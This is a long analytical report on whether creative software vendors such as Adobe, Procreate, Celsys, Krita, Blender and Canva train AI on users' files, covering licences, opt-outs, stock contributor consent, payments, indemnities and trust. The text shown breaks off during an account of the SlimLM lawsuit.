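# How creative software companies decide whether to train AI on users' work, and what it does to trust

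## What a software company can do with its customers' work

People use creative software to draw, design, edit photographs and video, and build 3D models. Adobe, an American company, makes Photoshop and Illustrator. Autodesk sells drafting and 3D programs to architects, engineers and film studios. Figma and Canva make design tools that run in a web browser. The Australian studio Savage Interactive makes the painting app Procreate, and the Japanese company Celsys makes the comics program Clip Studio Paint. Open-source projects such as Krita and Blender give their programs away. In this report, "vendor" means any maker of creative software, including open-source projects.

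Many vendors now offer generative AI models, which produce new images, text, video, designs or code. Developers train such a model by running a very large number of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles them. Customers' files would make good examples, and vendors often have access to them, so each vendor has to decide whether to use them.

### How vendors came to hold the files

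In the 1990s, illustrators bought a program on a disc, installed it and saved their pictures to a hard drive. The software company never received copies of the pictures, so it didn't have to decide whether to use them.

Cloud storage changed that, because files saved to the cloud are stored on the vendor's servers. Online features had the same effect even for people who never chose cloud storage, because they have to upload a picture before a tool on the vendor's machines can work on it. MakeUseOf, a technology site, dates Adobe's move to a largely cloud-based product to 2013.

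The owner of a boxed program could use it for years under the terms that came in the box. A subscription is a continuing contract, and the company revises its terms from time to time. Under the General Terms of Use that Adobe (2025) put into effect on 3 October 2025, a subscriber who does not accept a revision must stop using the software and cancel. Thirty days after the subscription ends, Adobe may delete anything the customer left on its servers.

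Vendors were learning from these files well before generative AI. On a help page archived in June 2017, Adobe told customers that its computers might analyse files they sent, received or stored through its cloud services, though not files on their own disks. In Adobe's example, if one user makes beach photographs look vibrant and another gives wedding photographs a soft light, the software can learn both treatments and suggest them to a third user. Customers could switch off the analysis.

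### Permission, analysis and training

Copyright gives an author control over copying, and a vendor cannot host a file without copying it. Terms of use therefore include a *licence to operate*, which lets the company copy, display and process users' files to run the service while users keep ownership. The wording of these licences often alarms people. Adobe's licence allows it to "reproduce", "distribute" and "create derivative works" from customers' cloud files, and to pass those rights on to contractors. The terms give routine examples of these uses: making backup copies, sharing files at the customer's direction and creating a thumbnail. Adobe also promises not to train generative models under this licence unless the customer asks it to, for example by ordering a custom model of their own style.

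*Content training* is the use of customers' files to train or fine-tune the vendor's AI models. *Content analysis* is automated processing of those files for other purposes, such as search, moderation or product improvement. Some analysis involves no training, such as counting how many customers work with layered files, but analysis can include training. In a set of answers about content analysis dated December 2023, Adobe wrote that it pooled customers' content and used the pool to "train our algorithms". A promise not to train *generative* AI still allows a company to train other models, such as one that finds the edge of a figure or recognises a face. On its privacy choices page, Adobe reserves the right to analyse files on its servers with machine learning. It rules out only the training of generative models, and excludes stock submissions from that promise.

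A vendor that wants to use customers' files can do so by default and let them *opt out*, or wait until they *opt in*. Adobe uses both approaches. Content analysis is opt-out for personal accounts, while generative training is opt-in for business customers. In its enterprise terms, Adobe says it will not train generative models on these customers' data without "express written consent", except for work done for that customer's sole benefit. Figma chose an opt-out for its cheaper plans in 2024. Individual subscribers are therefore the most likely to have their work used by default, and they have no administrator or legal department to review the settings.

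### Private, public and for sale

What a vendor may do also depends on where the customer has put the work. Only the customer and invited colleagues can open a private file. Anyone can see a publicly posted work, such as one on Behance, Adobe's portfolio site. A stock submission is a picture that its maker has put on a marketplace where strangers can buy licences to use it.

People can do more with a picture once it is posted publicly, whatever the vendor's policy. Adobe's staff may review public work, and outsiders can copy it. Adobe's statement of its approach to AI says the company bars third parties from collecting Behance work to train generative models and has taken steps to prevent it. This is a weaker assurance than a promise about its own conduct. Some public spaces also carry a broader licence. Under Adobe's generative AI terms of 23 April 2026 (Adobe, 2026), a customer who submits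 an AI-made image to an Adobe-hosted gallery gives the company a perpetual, irrevocable right to use the image and the prompt in marketing, and to let other customers build on them.

Stock submission goes furthest. Adobe trains Firefly, its own family of generative models, on material that includes the contents of its marketplace, Adobe Stock.

### One file, step by step

Suppose a freelance illustrator with a personal Adobe subscription paints a street market as a trial piece for a publisher. The publisher turns it down, and the illustrator keeps all the rights. Adobe is a useful example because one file can go through every stage in its products, though other vendors' terms differ.

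If the illustrator saves the picture only to a laptop, no model learns from it. Photoshop opens the file, which Adobe's terms call operational use, but Adobe states that it never scans or reviews local files. Photoshop may still report which features the illustrator uses, under a separate setting described in Adobe's *Usage Data FAQ*. Anyone who installs a beta version, however, agrees that Adobe may analyse their content, using human reviewers if necessary, even if they have opted out elsewhere. The terms do not explain how this is consistent with Adobe's statement about local files.

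**Saving to the cloud.** Adobe now holds a copy of the file too, and so may the hosting companies that store and deliver files for it. The licence to operate covers those copies. Saving also triggers another licence, which lets Adobe copy and convert the file for what it calls Content Analytics, the study of how people use the software and of characteristics of their files such as type and structure. This licence lasts until the illustrator opts out. Adobe trains no generative model on the picture, though the 2023 wording suggests that another kind of model could learn from it. If the illustrator were working on an employer's plan, the employer could open, keep or remove the file, and Adobe would have turned content analysis off automatically.

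**The moderation scan.** Adobe may automatically check cloud files for illegal or abusive material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Nobody new sees a file unless the system or another user flags it, and then a person may review it. The same terms permit this scan, and opting out of Content Analytics does not stop it. The scan runs an existing detector on the file rather than training one, and Adobe's ban on generative AI training also applies.

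**An AI edit by another company's model.** The illustrator selects an empty corner of the street, asks Photoshop to fill it with a fruit stall, and picks Google's Gemini 3.1 from the menu instead of Firefly. On a help page updated on 10 November 2026, Adobe says it shares the text prompt and any reference images with the chosen model, and that it offers such models only if the developer or the company hosting the model has agreed by contract not to train on those prompts and images. With some video models from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kuaishou, the files go to the developers themselves. So a third party handles at least part of the picture, if briefly. In *Photoshop + Nanobanana* (N385499802kn4, 2025), a thread on Adobe's forum, a customer asked how long such data is kept. A staff member answered that these edits may involve temporary storage of "selected regions", and that prompts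 and results may undergo short-term review to prevent abuse.

Permission is harder to pin down at this step than at any other. Adobe says nobody trains on the edit, but its generative AI terms treat the use of outside models as a matter between the customer and the third party. The forum post *Training on Prompt Data with Partner Models* (2025) points out that Runway, a video-model company, claims in its own terms the right to train on what users put in, while Adobe promises that this won't happen when Runway's models are used inside Adobe's apps. Adobe's contract with the provider would presumably settle the conflict, but the illustrator is not a party to that contract. Large customers have a clearer position. When they pay for partner models with Adobe's generative credits, Adobe counts those models as part of its own service under the customer's enterprise agreement.

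**Selling it on a stock site.** The illustrator uploads the finished picture to Adobe Stock. Adobe, partner sites that display the catalogue and every buyer can now hold copies. The contributor agreement of 18 June 2024 replaces the more limited licence of the earlier steps. The illustrator keeps ownership but grants Adobe perpetual rights that include "developing new features and services", and lets it license the picture to others (Adobe, 2024). Licences already granted remain in force if the illustrator later takes the picture down.

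Adobe may well train a generative model on a contributor's file. It reads its contributor agreement as permission to train Firefly, and in answers updated in September 2026 it told contributors that it offers no opt-out. It pays a yearly bonus at its own discretion. The 2026 payment depended on how much of a contributor's work Adobe had considered for training over twelve months and on how many licences to that work had sold.

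### What professionals have at stake

The most obvious worry is income, because a model trained on someone's pictures can produce substitutes for them. Gerald Carter, founder of the image archive Diversity Photos, told PetaPixel (*He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI*, 2026) that Adobe trained Firefly on his whole library under a contract he had signed in 2018, before any such product existed, and that Firefly now competes with him. Adobe offered him $1,173.93 for nearly 12,000 images, or about ten cents each, which he refused. An arbitrator dismissed nearly all his claims, and he withdrew the last because he could not afford to pursue it. This is Carter's account, and Adobe did not respond to PetaPixel. The case concerns pictures he had put up for licensing, so it is evidence about stock contracts but only weak evidence about private files.

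Copyright generally protects particular works but leaves others free to imitate an artist's style, so an artist may have no legal claim when a model produces passable imitations. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe's Promises to Creators* (2024) describes one such case, in which AI images "in the style of" the photographer Ansel Adams appeared for sale on Adobe Stock. Adobe has since tightened its moderation and proposed a US law against harmful AI imitation of artists.

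Customers' work can also contain secrets that belong to someone else. Professionals often work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep a client's unreleased material confidential. In *Nano Banana and confidentiality* (2025), a question on Adobe's forum that uses the nickname of Google's image model, a designer for large car companies wrote, "I can't risk a new car being sent off to google". Other users pointed to the promise not to train. The designer accepted that, then asked who at these companies could see the images and whether the same doubt had always applied to ordinary cloud saves.

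That designer had identified a real problem, because a strict NDA can forbid disclosure to any outsider, so that sending the file is a breach even if nobody trains on it. The customer also bears the risk, since Adobe's general terms require users to have every permission needed to grant its licences, and to cover Adobe's costs if their content leads to a claim. Customers were already worried about NDA work in June 2024, when Adobe's revised terms set off a public dispute. ITPro's *Adobe clarifies new terms of service after AI model training concerns* quoted some who feared they could no longer use Photoshop for it.

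### Trust in a vendor

None of these people can watch what happens on a vendor's servers, so they have to rely on its word. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a standard account of such reliance in organisational research, defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control the other. This willingness is supported by three qualities that the trusting party perceives in the other.

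- *Ability* is competence in a particular domain. For a software vendor, an example is keeping an unreleased car design from leaking off its servers. Excellent brushes are no evidence of this, because skill in one domain does not carry over to another.
- *Benevolence* is the belief that the other party wants to do one good, apart from its own profit. A vendor might show it by paying contributors for training when the contract does not oblige it to. Adobe's Firefly bonus fits that description on paper, though Carter took his as an insult.
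- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A vendor that promises not to train on private files, and keeps the promise once those files become valuable, shows integrity. Consistency is not enough by itself: a company that openly follows a rule its customers reject fails this test too.

Mayer and colleagues argued that these qualities can vary independently and that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. They devised the model for relations between individuals at work. Applying it to a company stretches it somewhat, but researchers apply it well beyond that setting. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026), for instance, includes survey questions about all three qualities in an AI assistant that helps people read Reddit posts.

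Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from cooperation. People may cooperate with someone they distrust because they have no alternative, or because outside controls will punish bad conduct. An illustrator whose clients all expect Photoshop files may renew the subscription every year despite trusting Adobe very little.

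## The case for offering no generative AI and training on nothing

A vendor can spare its customers many of these worries by never receiving their files. It can also refuse to offer generative AI at all. Procreate does both. Krita and Blender offer no generative features either, and Celsys cancelled a planned generative feature three days after announcing it.

The first argument for refusal is that developers trained the best-known image generators on pictures collected from the web, without asking the people who made them. A vendor that adds such a model to its software profits from that collection, even if it never trains on its own customers' files. Its customers also have the most to lose, because they would be paying for a tool that can produce substitutes for their work. Finally, people buy a drawing program in order to draw, and on this view, a button that produces the finished picture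 replaces that activity.

Offering no generative AI also helps artists vouch for their work. On Blender's developer forum, an artist commented on the *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a draft rule about AI-written code. This artist credits Blender beside each picture and adds that no generative AI went into it. The artist wrote that without being able to say this, "I'd largely have to stop using Blender". Audiences can believe such a statement more easily when the program has no generative features, because once it has them, people may suspect even artists who never use them.

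### Procreate's pledge

On 18 August 2024 Procreate posted a video on X in which its chief executive, James Cuda, promised not to introduce "any generative AI into our products". The caption read "We're never going there." According to Digital Trends, Cuda disliked what was happening in the industry and said the company always designed its products "with the idea that a human will be creating something".

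In its written statement, *AI is not our future*, Procreate added a complaint about training data. It describes generative AI as "built on a foundation of theft" and as a moral threat to human creativity. "Theft" is a moral charge here, because Procreate names no model or dataset and cites no legal finding.

The pledge leaves room for some uses of machine learning. Procreate calls machine learning "a compelling technology with a lot of merit" and objects only to the path that generative AI has taken. It could add a tool that uses a trained model to select a figure or steady a shaky line. It doesn't say where such a tool would become generative, and a feature that extends a painted background past the edge of the canvas would be hard to classify. According to Berger (2024), Cuda said in the video, "We don't know exactly where this story's gonna go", though he believed the company was on the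 right path.

Procreate still had the statement on its website in August 2026, and the sentences journalists had quoted two years earlier were unchanged. In the meantime, Adobe had added other companies' image models to Photoshop. Creative Bloq's *Procreate comes out swinging against AI* noted few complaints from creative people when the statement appeared, but first reactions online are weak evidence of what most of Procreate's customers want.

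### Celsys's reversal

Celsys first planned to add generative AI to Clip Studio Paint. It announced in *Clip Studio Paint to include experimental image generator palette in Winter Update* (29 November 2022) that version 1.13.0, due on 6 December, would include an experimental image generator palette. The palette would run Stability AI's Stable Diffusion model without any changes.

Celsys had tried to head off objections. It promised not to use customers' data to train the model, and not to collect data without "clear consent from the user". It planned to survey users anonymously and publish their prompts and results, without names, on a web page. It also warned that it could not guarantee the generated images would respect other people's rights, and asked users to rely on their own legal and moral judgement.

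On 2 December Celsys cancelled the feature and apologised. Celsys' *Clip Studio Paint will no longer implement an image generator function* (2022) lists seven concerns that users had raised. Users said that the model exploited other artists' intellectual property, and that nobody should use an artist's work in a dataset unless the artist had opted in. They also feared that the public would assume that anything made in Clip Studio Paint was AI output. Others wanted the company to work on existing features first. Celsys explained that it had been so preoccupied with the technology's creative uses that it "lost sight of what our core users want". Celsys' *Free Update for Illustration, Comic, Webtoon, and Animation App Clip Studio Paint* (2022) confirms that version 1.13.0 came out on schedule without the palette.

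Celsys had promised not to take its customers' files, and none of the seven concerns was about that. It dropped the feature anyway, because users objected to what Stability AI had done to other artists. The list of concerns is Celsys's own summary and includes no numbers, so readers can't tell from it how many of the program's 20 million users felt this way.

Under its new policy, Celsys will not add image generators "that present this kind of concern", and the notice on its website still uses that wording. It would allow a generator trained on the work of consenting artists, if users accepted one. Clip Studio Paint already had AI features for colouring drawings and estimating a figure's pose before the dispute, and Celsys did not promise to remove them.

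### Krita and Blender

Krita's team keeps AI out of the program but doesn't stop users from adding it. In an early announcement on the Krita Artists forum, *Change in policy for topics related to generative AI tools on Krita-artists*, the administrators wrote that the Krita team "doesn't support AI in its current state" and that they would delete posts promoting generative plugins. A later, stricter rule, *Plugins and Tools with integrated AI*, keeps plugins that contain or connect to any kind of AI off the forum, whether or not they generate pictures. The moderators described Krita's core as "AI free" and said the project planned to keep it that way. People can still write an AI plugin and run it in Krita, but they have to publicise it elsewhere.

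The moderators may make exceptions for small, local, open-source tools with ethically sourced training data. Their example is a tool that Krita built with the chipmaker Intel and released in December 2024. It uses a neural network, the kind of trained model behind most current AI, to turn a rough sketch into clean ink lines. In the forum thread *Introducing a New Project*, a developer promised that the tool would add no details of its own and that all the training pictures would come from artists who knew how they would be used. Krita's release announcement, *New: the Fast Sketch Plugin for Krita* (2024), described the data as "openly available". That is a looser description, because a picture can be openly available even if its maker never agreed to this use. Users can also train a version on their own computers with pairs of their own sketches and inked drawings.

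Even this tool drew suspicion. In *Feedback about the inclusion of New Fast line art feature*, one user acknowledged that the developers were asking for consent but worried about where Intel's funding would lead.

The project's developers also disagree among themselves. In the February 2024 mailing-list thread *Krita Commitment to Empowering Human Artists (CEHA)*, they discussed a proposed mission statement that its drafters described as non-binding. One participant opposed adding generative AI in the near future, but also opposed adopting the statement because they had not yet reached a final opinion on the technology.

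In 2026 the argument moved to whether programmers could use AI to write Krita's code. On 19 April Krita's maintainer, Halla Rempt, declared a moratorium until October on both using AI this way and discussing it. Rempt (2026), in *Moratorium on the use of AI for coding*, favoured a complete ban but saw no consensus, and predicted "a furious backlash from our users and supporters" if the project allowed such tools. KDE, the larger open-source community that Krita belongs to, had its own dispute that September, which, like Krita's, did not involve artists' files. According to Nate (2026), in *KDE and AI, and you, and me*, it began with draft guidelines for rejecting poor AI-written contributions and grew when people noticed a conference talk proposing an "AI-native KDE".

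Blender's developers have no current plans to add AI that generates artwork or 3D meshes from prompts, according to their *Guidelines for AI-enabled features*. They would consider AI that takes over repetitive work, such as cutting a figure out from a green screen, but the model must be able to run on the user's own machine and must have been built on "lawfully licensed content". Blender has for years included AI denoisers, which clean the grain from rendered images.

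Users questioned both parts of the policy. One thought that an example in the policy, software that fills in the movement between two poses, sounded "quite generative" and would replace animators' work. Another had published work under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse it on certain conditions, and felt that training AI on such work would be a violation even if lawful.

A dispute in spring 2026 was more about money than features. In late April, the Blender Foundation announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, would become a corporate patron of its development fund. Anthropic was to give €240,000 a year, according to Thacker (2026) in *Anthropic's patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation*. Some users called this a smart move, while one wrote, "I will never donate to you again".

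On 1 May the foundation's chairman, Francesco Siddi, apologised for not consulting contributors first. Siddi (2026) explained in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies* that Blender would take the money as a single donation instead of a membership, and added that Blender had no generative AI and no plans to integrate any. Donors have no say over Blender's direction under the Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy*, but the critics objected to the association itself. The foundation partly addressed their objection by ending the formal relationship while keeping the money.

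### Two promises that people often confuse

A vendor that offers no generative features hasn't necessarily promised to leave its customers' work alone. It could still use their files to train a model for selecting objects, or sell the files to an AI developer. A vendor can also make that promise while offering many AI features, as Adobe does.

Of the four vendors that refuse generative features, Celsys has written the most explicit promise about data. It also needs one most, because it stores customers' work. According to Clip Studio's *Notice for Cloud Services Terms Revision* (2025), users get 10 gigabytes of free cloud storage. But Celsys made the promise when it announced a generator it later cancelled, and did not repeat it in the cancellation notice. Part of the promise applied only to that model. The broader part, not to collect or use data without clear consent, would still allow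 Celsys to train on the work of anyone who agreed.

Procreate's statement on AI has no sentence about training. The company writes instead, "We do not have access to your art, by design." This is better than a promise in one respect, because Procreate can't train on pictures it never receives. However, it describes how the apps work now. If Procreate started storing customers' paintings on its own servers, the sentence would no longer be true, and the pledge against generative features would not prevent the company from training another kind of model on those paintings.

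According to a reply in the forum thread *Question about Fast Sketch tool*, Krita goes online only to fetch project news, to check for updates and possibly for a donor badge on Android, and it never takes users' artwork. Krita has no terms of service, and its open-source licence governs the program's code and places no conditions on the pictures people make.

Blender's guidelines contain no specific promise about users' files. The rule on lawfully licensed content limits which models the developers may include, regardless of who trained those models. Like Krita, Blender runs on the user's computer, so saving a scene doesn't send it to the developers.

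### What about people who want the tools?

Users who would like AI help lose out when software doesn't offer it. In the discussion of Krita's stricter forum rule, one user asked what could be wrong with training a model on your own drawings for your own use, and complained that Krita was already behind other programs.

A paediatrician in the same discussion raised the harder case of a disabled patient who, at twelve, became a state champion at the video game Counter-Strike using a controller that follows his eyes. The boy wants to draw, but the controller isn't precise enough. Since he can write, a language model could follow his written instructions and move Krita's drawing tools for him. He would choose the tool and decide where each line went. Anyone concerned for human creativity has reason to support such software, but the forum rule excludes it because it connects to AI.

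Another member answered that many assistive technologies don't need generative AI, and that people should develop better ones without it. The paediatrician admitted assuming too quickly that this was a good solution, but still thought that bans tend to make people hide what they do. The member may be right about future tools, but that answer doesn't give the boy anything he can use now.

A better reply is that these projects don't build the tools themselves but let others build them. Krita lets people write and use any plugins they like. The Blender Foundation maintains programming interfaces so that others can extend Blender, even in ways that go "beyond what's aligned with Blender's mission", and regards this as part of software freedom. Beier (2026) reports in *Higgsfield Brings AI Generation Into Blender. Oh, goodey* that an add-on from the AI company Higgsfield brought image generation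 into Blender's main window in September 2026. The add-on runs on remote machines and charges users in credits, so anyone who installs it has to consider how Higgsfield handles their work as well as how Blender does. Procreate's customers have less freedom because they can't alter the program, though they can export a picture and open it in another one.

People who oppose generative AI may disagree about tools trained only on a user's own drawings. Pàmies, Schaap and Hedblom (2026) built one such tool, Sketch-It, to help artists through creative block. Its two image-generating networks learn only from the user's own artwork. Someone who objects only to the use of other people's pictures has little reason to reject it, and one Krita user saw "no issue" with models trained on drawings used with permission. But someone who thinks a person should make the whole picture would still object. Procreate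 gives both reasons for refusing to offer generative AI, so training on artwork used with permission would address only one of them.

### Training that happens elsewhere

Refusal also doesn't stop AI developers from training on work they find on the web. Stability AI had already trained Stable Diffusion when Celsys cancelled its palette. Outsiders can copy a publicly posted Procreate painting as easily as a picture made in Photoshop. None of the four vendors has shown that its refusal led an AI developer to train on less.

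Some people who favor refusing generative AI never aimed to end it. Krita's administrators wrote of AI plugins, "We just don't want to be a part of it", and a person can reasonably decline to take part in something without expecting to end it. Others hope refusal will spread, like the MacStories writer who welcomed Procreate's pledge and wanted more developers of creative apps to take a similar stand. Users can change a vendor's mind, as they did at Celsys, but Celsys changed course because of its own customers and didn't need another vendor's example.

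The practical benefit is clearest for unpublished work. A character design for an unannounced game may never appear on the web, so the maker of the drawing program could be one of the few outsiders able to obtain it. But the protection comes from storing files locally, which a vendor could offer while also selling generative tools to users who want them.

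## The case for training only on licensed or volunteered work

Adobe stores customers' files and sells generative AI, so it can't offer the protections that Procreate does. It tries to answer the charge of theft by controlling what it trains Firefly on. Adobe says it uses licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and works whose copyright has expired. It says it has never trained Firefly on customers' content and does not mine websites or video hosting sites for material. Many other companies collect work from the web without permission, and Adobe writes, "We do not believe this is fair toward creators".

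Adobe agrees with Procreate that companies shouldn't train AI on people's work without permission, but unlike Procreate, it sees nothing wrong with image generators if the developer has licensed the training images. This position helps illustrators who mainly worry that someone will take their unpublished files, but not those who mainly worry about losing commissions.

### Why the policy appeals to businesses

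A business that publishes AI-made pictures faces two legal risks. The owners of the training pictures might sue the developer, and a court might then restrict a tool the business depends on. Someone might also sue the business for publishing a picture that looks too much like a protected work.

Licensed training data deals directly with the first problem but helps less with the second, since a model can produce something close to an existing picture even if its developer had permission to use every training example. Adobe's description of Firefly as "designed to be commercially safe" reflects this limit. Its *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024), written for large customers, explain that the phrase means an approach intended to reduce the risk of copyright or brand infringement. In its generative AI terms of April 2026, Adobe disclaims any warranty that Firefly's output won't violate someone's rights.

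Adobe covers part of the remaining risk for some customers with an *indemnity*, a promise to handle certain legal claims and pay what they cost. Under the April 2026 terms, the customer must have a Creative Cloud for teams or Creative Cloud for enterprise account and must have bought a Creative Cloud Pro Plus or Creative Cloud Edition 4 plan that comes with the indemnity. These terms don't cover a freelancer with an ordinary individual subscription.

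Suppose an advertising agency with an eligible plan uses one of the Firefly features on Adobe's list to generate a picture of a lighthouse, then exports it for a client's poster. A photographer sues, claiming that the picture copies a photograph. The agency has to notify Adobe promptly, admit nothing without Adobe's written consent, and let Adobe control the case, including any settlement. In return, Adobe defends the claim and pays any final court award or any settlement it agrees to. Adobe covers claims about copyright, trademarks, privacy and publicity rights, which protect people against commercial use of their name or likeness.

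The exclusions matter because professionals rarely publish raw output. Adobe won't pay for a claim that arises from a change the agency made to the picture, even if it made the change in Photoshop. It also excludes claims that arise from combining the picture with other material, or from the context in which the agency used it. If the agency repainted the tower and the photographer's claim is about the repainted part, Adobe won't cover it. If the agency only warmed the color of the sky, it has a better argument for cover, because the claim would arise from the lighthouse that Firefly produced. Adobe also excludes a claim that an uploaded reference photograph would have caused by itself.

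The 2026 terms cap Adobe's total liability at $10,000 for each output, or for each claim or set of related claims. That is low for a copyright case, since US courts can award up to $30,000 in statutory damages for one infringed work even when the infringement wasn't wilful, and lawyers' fees can exceed that. In 2024 Adobe told enterprise customers that the liability cap in their existing contracts would apply. But the 2026 terms impose the $10,000 cap regardless of any other agreement, so a large customer would want to agree with Adobe in writing which cap governs its purchase.

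I think Adobe's indemnity is a modest form of insurance. Adobe is willing to put some money behind its claims about Firefly, but the amount is small enough that it could make the offer without being certain about every picture in the training set.

Businesses also want to know what happens to their own files. Adobe promises not to train generative models on them, but the 2024 answers make an exception for work done as part of its improvement or feedback programs. A company with unreleased products would have to check whether any of its staff had joined one.

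### What stock contributors agreed to

Adobe can avoid training on its customers' private files partly because people who sell work through Adobe Stock provide much of Firefly's training data. The fairness of the policy therefore depends heavily on how those sellers came to agree to that use of their work.

The timing is awkward for Adobe because the people whose pictures went into the first Firefly models had uploaded them before Adobe offered any such product or had announced a payment for training. Gerald Carter, who tried to stop Adobe from training on his image library, signed his contract in 2018. Adobe released the first public test version of Firefly in March 2023 and introduced a bonus for contributors that September. The contributor agreement described earlier dates from June 2024.

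Adobe's best defense is that selling stock pictures always involves giving up control. A photographer who uploads a picture of a lighthouse to a stock site expects strangers to use it in brochures and advertisements the photographer didn't choose. Contributors accept a broad license in exchange for access to those buyers. By Carter's own account, the arbitrator dismissed nearly all of Carter's claims, which gives this defense some legal support, though only from one dispute.

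Permission under a contract is weaker than consent in the ordinary sense. A model trained on a photographer's whole catalog can compete with that catalog in a way that a brochure using one picture doesn't, and someone who signed up with Adobe in 2018 had little reason to consider that when deciding whether the royalties were worth it. People who have uploaded pictures since 2023 accept the same terms, but their consent is more convincing because they could find out beforehand that Adobe trains on submissions.

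Adobe also offers contributors no opt-out, so they can't refuse training and keep selling. This is hard to reconcile with the *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc. Complaint* (2026), filed by the novelist Molly Tanzer, which claims that artists can keep their images out of Firefly's training data with a "do not train" tag.

Contributors who leave give up future sales, and removing a picture may not withdraw the permission Adobe already has, because the rights granted under the 2024 agreement are perpetual. People who have spent years building a large collection lose the most by leaving, and they have also supplied the most training material.

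### What the payments are worth

Adobe's offer to Carter averaged just under ten cents per image. At that rate, a contributor with 500 images would receive about $49, and one with 100 would receive less than $10.

Actual payments won't follow this average closely because sales also count toward the bonus. Two people with 500 pictures each could receive very different amounts. Judging by Carter's offer, which is only a single case, a bonus at around this rate would not replace even one lost commission.

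It's hard to say what a fair price would be. One picture among a very large number makes almost no difference to a model, which is an argument for paying very little for it, but the collection as a whole makes Firefly possible. A market price normally means that the seller could have refused, but Adobe sets the bonus at its own discretion and contributors can't withhold their pictures from training, so they can't bargain over the collection's value.

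Tanzer argues that by paying image makers each year, Adobe has admitted that it must get permission from authors and pay them too. That seems too strong, because a company can pay people to earn goodwill without believing that the law requires it. The argument is stronger as a moral one, because if it's fair to pay photographers for training data, Adobe needs a reason to treat novelists differently.

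### Canva and volunteered work

Besides using stock contracts, a vendor can license training data by asking people whether they want to contribute, as Krita's developers did for their sketch-cleaning tool.

Canva has tried it on a larger scale. In October 2023, when it introduced a set of AI tools called Magic Studio, it committed $200 million over three years to designers in its creator program who agreed to let it train on their work. These designers make the templates, illustrations and other elements that Canva's customers use in their designs. Canva also said that it wouldn't train on customers' private designs without permission. It made both promises before it bought Affinity, a maker of professional design software, in 2024.

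Canva's arrangement is better for contributors than Adobe's in one important respect, because a designer can decline training and still supply templates. The headline sum averages about $67 million a year, but calculating what a typical designer earned would require knowing how many agreed and how Canva divided the money. The share who agreed would also be good evidence about consent. If most designers agreed after reading a clear offer, that would suggest the price was acceptable. A low share would suggest that many of Adobe's contributors might also refuse if they could.

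When a company announces that it trains on private designs with customers' permission, the default setting matters more than the word "permission." If training is on by default, the company can count customers who never opened the privacy menu as having agreed, even though they didn't make a decision the way someone does by reading a question and clicking "yes."

### AI-made pictures in Firefly's training set

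In April 2024 the Bloomberg journalists Rachel Metz and Brody Ford reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images made with other companies' AI tools, including Midjourney. People had submitted them to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-generated work. These images made up about 5% of the training images.

Adobe replied that AI-generated images were a small part of the collection, and that it moderates everything submitted to Adobe Stock to keep out things like trademarks, recognizable characters and artists' names. In a later business document quoted in the Tanzer complaint, it described its training images as "vetted and humanly verified to be copyright compliant".

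Moderation can catch a famous cartoon character, but it can't resolve the main objection, which is about what the generator was trained on. Suppose a developer trains a generator on paintings collected from the web without permission. Someone uses that generator to make a picture and sells it on Adobe Stock, and Adobe trains Firefly on the picture. Adobe has a license from the person who uploaded it, but not from the painters, whose work indirectly contributed to Firefly.

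It is uncertain how much Adobe benefited from the AI-made pictures. They were only 5% of Firefly's training images, and the report doesn't show that Firefly would have been noticeably worse without them. But Adobe had advertised Firefly as the alternative to models built on collected work, which its chief strategy officer, Scott Belsky, described as "openly scraped". A company that makes this comparison should expect questions about the 5%.

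Adobe also bars customers from using anything Firefly generates to train or improve another AI model, directly or indirectly. So Adobe evidently thinks that training on a generator's output takes something of value from the company that built it. It would be odd for Adobe to think this about Firefly's pictures but see no similar issue with training on Midjourney's.

Moderators also have trouble with AI imitations of particular artists, like the Ansel Adams pictures mentioned earlier. In November 2026, Ian Dean reported in Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* that Adobe says resemblance doesn't prove copying. Adobe is right, since two photographers can take similar pictures of the same beach. But this means a moderator often can't tell from a single upload whether it is an imitation, so some imitations will probably get through and become licensed content.

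### Other companies' models inside Firefly

Adobe originally used the name Firefly for its own models, and now also uses it for a wider creative studio. Adobe (2026) said on 10 November that the studio offers models from ByteDance, Google, Kling, OpenAI, ElevenLabs and others alongside its own.

Adobe's promise about licensed and public-domain data covers only the Firefly models. Dean complained that a designer "could be forgiven for assuming the Adobe badge applies to everything" in the app. He acknowledged that Adobe explains the difference between Firefly and outside models in its documentation, but wanted it to be much clearer when someone generates a picture. Under the legal terms, Adobe provides outside models "solely as a convenience" and defines the indemnity by a list of Firefly features.

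Adobe says creators should be able to choose which model they use. Many want several models, because one may be better at lettering and another at video. Customers who care about training data can stay with Adobe's own models, but only if they know which model is running. The new version of Firefly includes an assistant, the Creative Agent, that carries out multi-step jobs. Users can pick a model for the session or leave it on "Auto-Select", which lets the agent pick one based on the output. Someone who leaves that setting on may get a picture from a model they would have avoided.

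There is also a problem of principle that I don't think customer choice solves. Adobe has said that collecting work from the web without permission is unfair to creators. If it believes this, it needs to explain why it sells access to outside models without making the same promise about their training data. Adobe may offer other companies' models, but its reputation then depends on all the models it sells. It could reduce the problem by publishing what each partner has told it about training data, or by letting customers hide every model that doesn't meet Firefly's standard.

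### The SlimLM lawsuits

The most serious legal challenge to Adobe's reputation on training data concerns text rather than pictures. Elizabeth Lyon, who writes guides for other writers, sued Adobe on 16 December 2025, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). She alleges that Adobe used pirated books, including hers, to train SlimLM, its family of small language models for working with documents on mobile devices.

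Her argument depends on tracing one dataset back to another:

1. Someone copied nearly 200,000 books from a *shadow library*, a website that distributes pirated books, and made them into a dataset called Books3.
2. The company Together included Books3 in a larger collection called RedPajama.
3. The company Cerebras made SlimPajama from RedPajama. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025), on a site that tracks AI copyright suits, quotes Lyon's claim that SlimPajama is "directly derived" from it.
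4. Adobe trained SlimLM on SlimPajama.

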